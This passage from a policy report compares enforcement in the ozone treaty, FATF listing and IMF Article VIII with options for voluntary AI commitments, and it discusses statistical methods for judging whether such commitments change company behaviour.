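| Substitutes | Other chemicals could cool a refrigerator | No known safer product does everything an advanced model does |
| An independent check | Scientists measure the air | Nothing comparable |
| Money for poorer members | The Multilateral Fund | No fund tied to AI commitments |

The main advantage AI has over nuclear technology, for governments trying to control it, is its small number of suppliers. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Governments could therefore count advanced chips and restrict who gets them.

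The lack of substitutes is probably the most serious problem. A chemical company could stop making CFCs and sell substitutes to the same customers. An AI developer that holds back a dangerous model may lose its customers to a rival, so the promise is "deep" in the sense that worries Downs and colleagues.

### The FATF lists

FATF, the body behind the money-laundering evaluations, has almost no power to punish a country. It publishes two lists of countries with weak controls, and most of the pressure on those countries comes from banks and investors.

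A country usually enters the process after a poor evaluation. In the previous round, for example, a country qualified if it had low or moderate ratings on at least nine of the eleven outcomes, including at least two low ratings. It then normally had a year to improve. If it made too little progress, FATF agreed on an action plan with its government and put the country on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. FATF updates the lists three times a year. A country leaves once it has largely completed its plan, a visiting team has confirmed the reforms and FATF's members have agreed. South Africa joined the grey list in February 2023 with 22 actions to complete and left in October 2025.

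The "black list" is for the most serious cases, which at the end of 2025 were Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. FATF asks governments to make their banks carry out extra checks on business with these countries, and in the worst cases to impose further restrictions. It does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries, but the European Union generally adds those countries to its own list, which obliges European banks to make the checks.

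Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors treat FATF's lists as information about risk. She found that listed countries were more likely than others to pass the laws on terrorist financing that FATF wanted. In Thailand, banks that feared for their foreign business helped persuade the government to act. Her study is good evidence that listing speeds up legislation, but the markets' influence is harder to separate from that of the action plan and diplomatic attention that come with listing. A new law also does not show that a country catches more criminals.

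Estimates of the cost vary widely:

- Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 emerging and developing countries and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.
- Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, found that grey-listed countries received up to 7–10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change.
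- Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017), in *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows*, found no consistent effect on flows between banks.

The first estimate means a loss of $7.6 billion for an economy of $100 billion, which seems very high for a list that requires no sanctions. Countries often have other problems that deter investors when they are listed, and statistical methods can only partly correct for this. Listing probably has some cost, but its size is uncertain.

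Poorer countries have reason to call the system unfair. They have fewer officials to write laws and prepare for assessors, and most had no say in FATF's standards. A rich country with weak rules on disclosing who owns its companies may handle far more dirty money, but investors are unlikely to abandon it. Listing can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Banks may close the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms rather than pay for extra checks, and some governments have used FATF's standards as an excuse to harass campaign groups.

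FATF began a project on these side effects in 2021. In October 2024 it changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and larger financial sectors. The least developed countries now face review only if FATF considers them a significant risk, and they get up to two years to improve before it can list them. FATF expected this to halve the number of poorer countries in the review process. FATF took well over a decade to make these changes, so an AI initiative should adopt similar rules from the start.

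### Consequences that AI initiatives could use now

The New Delhi Declaration created no means of enforcement, as DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out. Governments could still attach consequences to voluntary promises without a treaty:

| Consequence | Who would have to agree | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension from the list of signatories | The signatories or the host, although the OECD's pilot rules already allow it for HAIP | Matters only if customers or officials look at the list |
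| Conditions in public contracts | Each government, within its procurement law | The government may badly need the product |
| Access to shared computing power | Whoever funds it | Has little effect on the largest developers |
| Access to shared testing | The testing institutes | Withdrawing it could make models less safe |
| Money and training | Donor governments | Does little for a signatory that is unwilling to comply |

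Public contracts look the most promising, since a government can act alone. The conditions should apply to every bidder. If a government penalised only signatories that broke the incident-alert promise, a company that had never signed could send no alerts and still win the contract, which would give companies a good reason not to sign. The nine governments behind the Paris Call could agree on a standard clause, but they would first have to add deadlines to the Call.

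Withdrawing shared testing is a poor penalty, because unsafe companies need testing most. An institute could instead stop such a company from using the institute's name in advertising. Access to shared computing power is a better reward for universities, small firms and poorer countries, which often can't afford enough of their own.

Belfield describes a much stronger option, in which governments would let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it followed safety rules. This would matter even to the biggest developers, but it would need legislation, and a voluntary initiative couldn't impose it.

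Third parties could add to these penalties, as they do for FATF. For example, an insurer might charge more to cover a hospital that uses a suspended company's models. Banks have a strong reason to follow FATF, because their regulators may fine them for handling dirty money. But a business that buys AI usually has no such reason, and may choose the most capable model whatever the reviewers say. Governments should avoid asking AI companies to punish each other, since an agreement to shut out a rival could break competition law.

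A simple procedure for a company that sends late alerts might work as follows:

1. The secretariat publishes the finding, and the company has 30 days to explain.
2. If the explanation is poor, the company has another 60 days to agree on a plan with dates. A small company can ask for help.
3. If it misses the plan's deadlines, the secretariat suspends it from the list and informs government buyers.
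4. The secretariat reinstates it as soon as an outside examiner confirms that it has carried out the plan.

The third step should follow automatically unless most signatories vote against it, so that one friendly government cannot block it.

### When threats make signatories leave or report less

Penalties in a voluntary initiative work only on signatories that want to stay. Suppose keeping a promise costs a company $20 million. It can comply, cheat or leave, and its gain from each is

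comply = value of membership − cost of the promise

cheat = value of membership − (chance of getting caught × loss if caught)

leave = 0

In the first three rows of this table, a company that gets caught loses only its membership. In the last row it also pays a $40 million penalty. Amounts are in millions of dollars:

| Value of membership | Chance of getting caught | Loss if caught | Comply | Cheat | Best choice |
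|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 30 | 10 | 15 | Cheat |
| 30 | 80% | 30 | 10 | 6 | Comply |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | 30 | 25 | Comply |
| 15 | 50% | 55 | −5 | −12.5 | Leave |

A company that cheats will comply if detection improves or membership becomes more valuable. A heavy penalty, however, drives out a company that gains little from membership. Initiatives should therefore build up the benefits of membership before they add severe penalties. The model does not account for the embarrassment of leaving, which may keep some well-known companies in, or for the harm that cheating does to everyone else.

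Victor explains that many developing countries joined the ozone treaty to avoid trade sanctions, without knowing how they would meet their targets, and then opposed a tougher procedure for dealing with failures. He recommends negotiating commitments and consequences together. For AI, this would mean telling companies before they sign what happens if they miss a deadline.

Penalties can also make reported data less reliable. In 1995 five developing countries reported consumption above the limit for special treatment, which put their money from the Fund at risk. Kuwait then said that its figure contained a typing error, and Lebanon disputed the population statistics behind its own. Each correction brought the country back below the limit. The corrections may have been honest, but both countries had an obvious incentive to make them. The Committee now approves changes to baselines only with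 supporting evidence, and in 2025 it turned down requests from Armenia and Somalia because they had supplied too little evidence.

An AI company has more to hide and is harder to check. Suppose admitting a late alert costs it $2 million in lost contracts, while getting caught hiding one costs $10 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, hiding the alert costs an average of only $1 million, so the company has a financial reason to hide it. If whistleblower protection raises the chance to 30%, the average cost of hiding it rises to $3 million, and admitting it becomes cheaper. Admitting it would also be cheaper at the original 10% chance if the cost of doing so fell to $500,000.

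Initiatives should therefore reserve their harshest penalties for false or missing reports and for broken action plans. A company that reports its own failure should normally get a deadline to fix it, as Israel did, and lose its benefits only if it does nothing.

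## Finding out whether the initiative changed anything

Suppose all ten signatories of an initiative publish their test results, as they promised. If nine of them already did so before they signed, the initiative persuaded one company at most. It may also have kept some of the nine from stopping, but a compliance rate of 100% doesn't show that either. The effect of an initiative is

effect = what signatories did − what the same signatories would have done without it

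Nobody can observe what signatories would have done if they hadn't signed. Comparing them with non-signatories can mislead, because companies and governments choose whether to sign, and those that already behave well give up the least by signing. Researchers call this problem selection. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) compares it to a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If mostly sick people take it, they may still be less healthy than the others afterwards, so a drug that works could look useless. International agreements more often attract those that already behave well, which makes the agreements look more effective than they are.

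### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

Political scientists have debated selection in unusual detail in the case of one promise that governments make to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty agree not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports and interest on loans. Each member decides when to accept the article and can't formally withdraw afterwards. The IMF rarely punishes violations.

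The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. By von Stein's count, signatories had restrictions in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26%), and non-signatories had them in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%). Anyone who compared only these figures would attribute the 50-percentage-point difference to Article VIII.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, adjusted for the time since a country's last restriction and for economic conditions that might make a government restrict payments, such as slow growth and unstable trade prices. After these adjustments, a country that had not signed had an 87% chance of imposing restrictions, compared with 69% for a similar signatory. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restriction and almost vanished after six years, by which time countries seldom brought restrictions back whether or not they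 had signed.

Simmons argues that a government that breaks a legal promise loses its reputation with investors and traders. Pressure from the IMF seems a less likely explanation, because countries borrowing from it restricted payments more often than others. Simmons also analysed why governments sign, but left that analysis out of the estimate of what signing changed, partly because the economic variables seemed likely to account for it already.

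von Stein looked at what the signatories had done beforehand. In roughly the four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually encouraged governments to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions, so the signature may have marked a change that had already happened.

Economic data can't fully correct for this, because some of the reasons for signing, such as a finance minister's belief in open markets, are not in any dataset. Von Stein estimated three equations together: one for whether a country signs, one for whether signatories restrict payments and one for whether non-signatories do. If countries that sign despite a low predicted chance of signing also restrict payments less often than predicted, the model attributes the pattern to an unmeasured factor that affects both, and removes it from the estimated effect of signing. This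 left an effect of 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and almost none after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screened out governments that were unlikely to comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain those that sign. A government that expects to damage its reputation by breaking a promise has good reason to prepare before making it, so some of the improvement before signing could be an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had considered this possibility but doubted it, partly because countries behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse afterwards, whereas a government worried about its reputation should have kept up its good behaviour.

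Their statistical objections are stronger. Von Stein's model relies on an untestable assumption about how the hidden causes are distributed. It also includes a variable that is positive only for countries that have already signed, which makes the method's estimates unreliable however much data is used. When Simmons and Hopkins removed only the correction for hidden causes, the estimated effect one year after the last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the gap between the two earlier studies therefore came from other choices, especially how each adjusted for the time since a country's last restriction.

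They then used matching, comparing each signatory with a non-signatory that had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and was similar on many other measures. These included membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital, which they used as signs of a government's political will.

| Comparison | How it deals with selection | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
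|---|---|---|
| Raw figures | It doesn't | 50 points |
| Simmons | Adjusts for economic conditions | 18 points, with a peak of 27 |
| von Stein | Also models hidden causes | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matches similar countries | 18 points in the year of signing and 24 in the next |

The matched estimates are imprecise, with 95% ranges of −1 to 36 points for the year of signing and 4 to 43 points for the following year. Matching also changed which countries were in the comparison, because about a third of the 66 signatories had no close match. In one of the matched samples, the share of future signatories with restrictions barely fell before they signed, from 70.5% to 65.9%. Countries that had liberalised before signing seem to have largely dropped out. The result may be right for governments that still had restrictions to lift when they signed,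 but it is weaker evidence about the others.

Matching can't remove unmeasured differences either. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, showed this with a placebo test. They took 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies of subjects with little or no link to trade, such as torture and literacy, and added membership of the WTO or its predecessor as a possible cause. About 10% of the analyses should have shown an effect by chance, but 34% did. Matching lowered the figure only to 31%, and allowing for permanent differences between countries lowered it to 29%. Since trade rules might have real indirect effects, they repeated the test with a convention on trade in endangered species, and 27% still showed an effect.

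Article VIII probably did restrain some governments in the first years after they lifted restrictions, though by far less than the raw 50-point difference. Von Stein plotted what signatories were doing for several years before they signed, which was the simplest step in the dispute and the most useful one for someone reviewing an AI initiative.

### Difference-in-differences

Reviewers can allow for some selection by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose 40% of signatory companies published test results before an initiative and 60% did so two years later, while the share of non-signatories rose from 30% to 45%:

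| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Non-signatories | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
| Gap | 10 points | 15 points | **+5 points** |

The initiative's host might claim the full 20 points. But non-signatories improved by 15 points without signing anything, so the "difference-in-differences" estimate is

(60 − 40) − (45 − 30) = 5 points

This method removes any permanent difference between the groups, such as the 10-point lead that signatories started with. It assumes that without the initiative, signatories would have improved by the same 15 points as everyone else, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate before anyone signed. If signatories were already improving by 5 points more than the others every two years, the initiative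 may have had no effect. In *Treaties and Human Rights*, Chilton and Posner (2018) argue that some apparent benefits of human rights treaties may come from trends that researchers failed to account for.

The answer can also depend on the scale, such as percentage points or percentage growth. In the example, both groups grew by half, from 40% to 60% and from 30% to 45%, so a reviewer who expected equal percentage growth would put the effect at zero. Reviewers should choose the scale before they see the results.

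The estimate is too low if non-signatories copy signatories. Suppose that both groups would have risen by 8 points without the initiative, and that it adds 12 points among signatories and 7 among non-signatories, whose customers now expect published results. These figures match the table, so the estimate is still 5 points, but the true effect on signatories is 12. The better an initiative is at setting a standard for the whole industry, the more this method understates its effect.

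A new law that covers both groups can hide the effect completely. If every company has to publish, signatories go from 40% to 100% and non-signatories from 30% to 100%. The estimate is 60 − 70 = −10 percentage points, as though the initiative had reduced publishing. If the law covers only large developers and most of them are signatories, the estimate is too high because it includes the law's effect.

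Small numbers are another problem. With 20 companies in each group, the 5 points represent one company. Even if no company that already published results stopped doing so, the 95% range would run from about −19 to +29 points.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

Most treaties have had far less scrutiny than Article VIII, but researchers have tried to combine the available evidence. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a systematic review that they and their colleagues published in 2022. The team found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

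Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have joined it for the diplomatic credit, knowing they would face few consequences for breaking it.

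Enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice that seemed likely to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Most existing and proposed reviews of AI initiatives consist of oversight and transparency, so there is reason to doubt that they will work without enforcement.

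There are good reasons not to take the result too literally. The studies measured very different things, from trade flows to child labour, so the team converted every result into a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. Suppose one treaty cuts a harm by 10 points with a standard error of 5, and another cuts it by 1 point with a standard error of 0.25. The first has a Z of 2 and the second a Z of 4, although the first reduced the harm ten times as much. Z therefore indicates how confident we can be that an effect exists, but is a poor measure of its size. Trade economists' studies may get high Z values partly because they draw on long, detailed records.

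Pooling also can't remove selection bias from the original studies. One of the review's most striking results is that the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was associated with less child labour. The effect could be real, since trade can make families richer. But Chaudoin and colleagues repeatedly produced the same kind of unexpected benefit from trade membership with their placebo.

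The finding on enforcement has its own selection problem, because governments decide which treaties get sanctions. If they accept sanctions mainly for promises they already expect to keep, as Downs and colleagues' argument implies, treaties with enforcement will look effective whether or not the sanctions do anything. The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, did at least list the comparison before the team had any results. But the protocol's examples of enforcement include "naming and shaming" as well as fines, while the later summary mentions only financial sanctions and expulsion. This difference matters for AI because naming is often the only penalty available.

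Some treaties may also appear to have no effect because, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge, researchers have not examined them rigorously enough to detect benefits. The review gives good reason to doubt that an agreement without enforcement will work, but it doesn't prove that oversight is useless. Creamer and Simmons's work on human rights reporting, for example, suggests that oversight can help.

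### Records from before and after

Studies that estimate what an AI commitment caused are rare, if they exist at all. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments, and scored them only once, so their study has no earlier scores or comparison group.

Researchers could still fill part of this gap by applying the same 30 indicators to archived copies of what the sixteen companies had published by June 2023, just before the first signatures. If a company already met 15 indicators then and met 20 at the end of 2024, the commitments could account for at most five of those 20. A comparison group would be harder to find. Mistral AI and xAI did not sign, but both were founded in 2023, so they have almost no record from before the commitments.

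The prospects are better for the Paris Call because it is recent. Anyone can still save dated copies of what its signatories have published, and do the same for Google and Meta, which didn't sign. The companies would have to supply any private figures. Under the rewritten incident-alert promise, each company would give a total for the previous twelve months, but quarterly figures over two years would be much more useful, because a single total can't show a trend. The record should also start before negotiations did. A company that expects to sign in November may change its practices in September, and a baseline from October would already include that change.

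### Staggered joining

If companies join at different times, reviewers can compare those that have joined with those that will join later. Future signatories make a better comparison group than companies that never sign because, like the companies that have already joined, they are willing to sign. Reviewers should not use early signatories as the comparison for later ones, because the early ones may still be changing as a result of signing.

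Comparing early and late signatories would reveal little about the effect of the White House commitments. Fifteen of the sixteen companies signed within about two months of each other, too short a time for most practices to change. Apple signed a year later, but one company is too few to serve as a comparison group.

An initiative can get better evidence by reviewing its signatories in random order. Suppose 20 companies have signed and the staff can review ten every six months. They could draw ten names for January and leave the others until July, then count in June how many companies in each group had fixed a known weakness. Because the order would be random, selection could not explain a difference between the groups. The comparison would measure the effect of being reviewed, which is easier to study than the effect of signing and probably more useful to the people who run the reviews.

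This comparison would detect only large effects. If nine of the ten examined companies fixed the weakness and four of the others did, the difference would narrowly miss statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The companies waiting for July might also start preparing early, as governments do before a money-laundering evaluation, which would make the examinations look less effective than they are.

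### Tracing decisions inside companies

With so few companies, reviewers may learn more by studying how particular decisions were made. Process tracing means reconstructing a decision step by step and looking for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others. Both sides of the Article VIII dispute recommend something similar. Von Stein urges researchers doing case studies to examine why governments signed and what they had been doing long before they signed. Simmons and Hopkins suggest studying the matched pairs closely to find out what the data left out.

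Suppose a company delays a model by three weeks so that outsiders can test it. It might have done this because of its promise, a new law, a customer's demand or its own engineers' worries. An examiner with access to internal documents could look for:

- Minutes or budgets from before the negotiations. If they already include the tests, the promise probably didn't cause them.
- Earlier releases. If the company had always allowed three weeks, nothing changed.
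- Objections. If a manager wanted to skip the tests and lost the argument because of the promise, that is strong evidence of an effect.
- Other markets. If the company runs the tests only where a law requires them, the law is the better explanation.

Some evidence is much more informative than others. Suppose the examiner begins with even odds that the promise caused the delay, and finds a memo that cites the promise. Staff often cite promises to justify what they already wanted to do, so perhaps such a memo would exist in 60% of cases where the promise mattered and 30% where it didn't. The chance that the promise mattered rises to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or 67%. Suppose instead the examiner finds that the company had cut the tests from its budget and restored them a week after signing. If that would happen in 30% of cases where the promise mattered and 3% where it didn't, the chance rises to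 91%.

These percentages are guesses, but writing them down before opening the files makes it harder to treat every document as confirmation. The main obstacle is access, because companies can choose which documents to show, and one that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to exaggerate how much its voluntary promises achieve. Interviews with former employees would provide a partial check.

### Forecasts registered in advance

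Reviewers can also ask forecasters to predict what would happen without the initiative. Before the signing, the forecasters would estimate what share of likely signatories will publish test results in two years' time, once assuming the initiative goes ahead and once assuming it doesn't. Someone outside the initiative would store dated copies of the forecasts so that nobody could adjust them later.

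Suppose the forecasters predict that 55% of signatories would publish without the initiative, and 60% eventually do. The apparent effect is 5 points. But the forecasters also predicted 38% for non-signatories, and the actual figure was 45%, so they underestimated the general trend by 7 points. If they underestimated signatories by the same amount, the corrected effect is 60 − (55 + 7) = −2 points. The reviewer could not have detected this error without the forecast for non-signatories.

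The correction relies on an assumption much like parallel trends, and forecasters could be badly wrong about a field that changes this fast. But the method is inexpensive, and it works even when every major company signs, leaving no comparison group.

### Separating promises from laws

Voluntary AI promises now overlap with laws in the European Union, California and New York. New York's RAISE Act takes effect less than two months after the Paris Call, so a simple comparison of 2026 with 2027 would not separate the effects of the Call from those of the Act.

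The best way to separate the initiative's effect from the law's is to track practices that signatories promised but no law requires. For example, according to CeSIA, about a fifth of the questions in the HAIP questionnaire cover topics that are not in EU rules. If signatories improve as much on that fifth as on the rest, the law can't fully explain the improvement. If they improve only where the law applies, the promises probably added little. Reviewers should sort the practices by whether a law requires them before collecting results, and check the sorting again whenever a new law takes effect.

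An initiative can also work by shaping the law. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already promised to do. If legislators took the requirement from those commitments, the commitments may have had their largest effect on companies that never signed them, and a comparison of signatories with non-signatories would miss it. To find out, researchers would also need to check whether early drafts of the bill, committee hearings and sponsors' notes mention the commitments, and whether the sponsors had proposed the same rule before Seoul.
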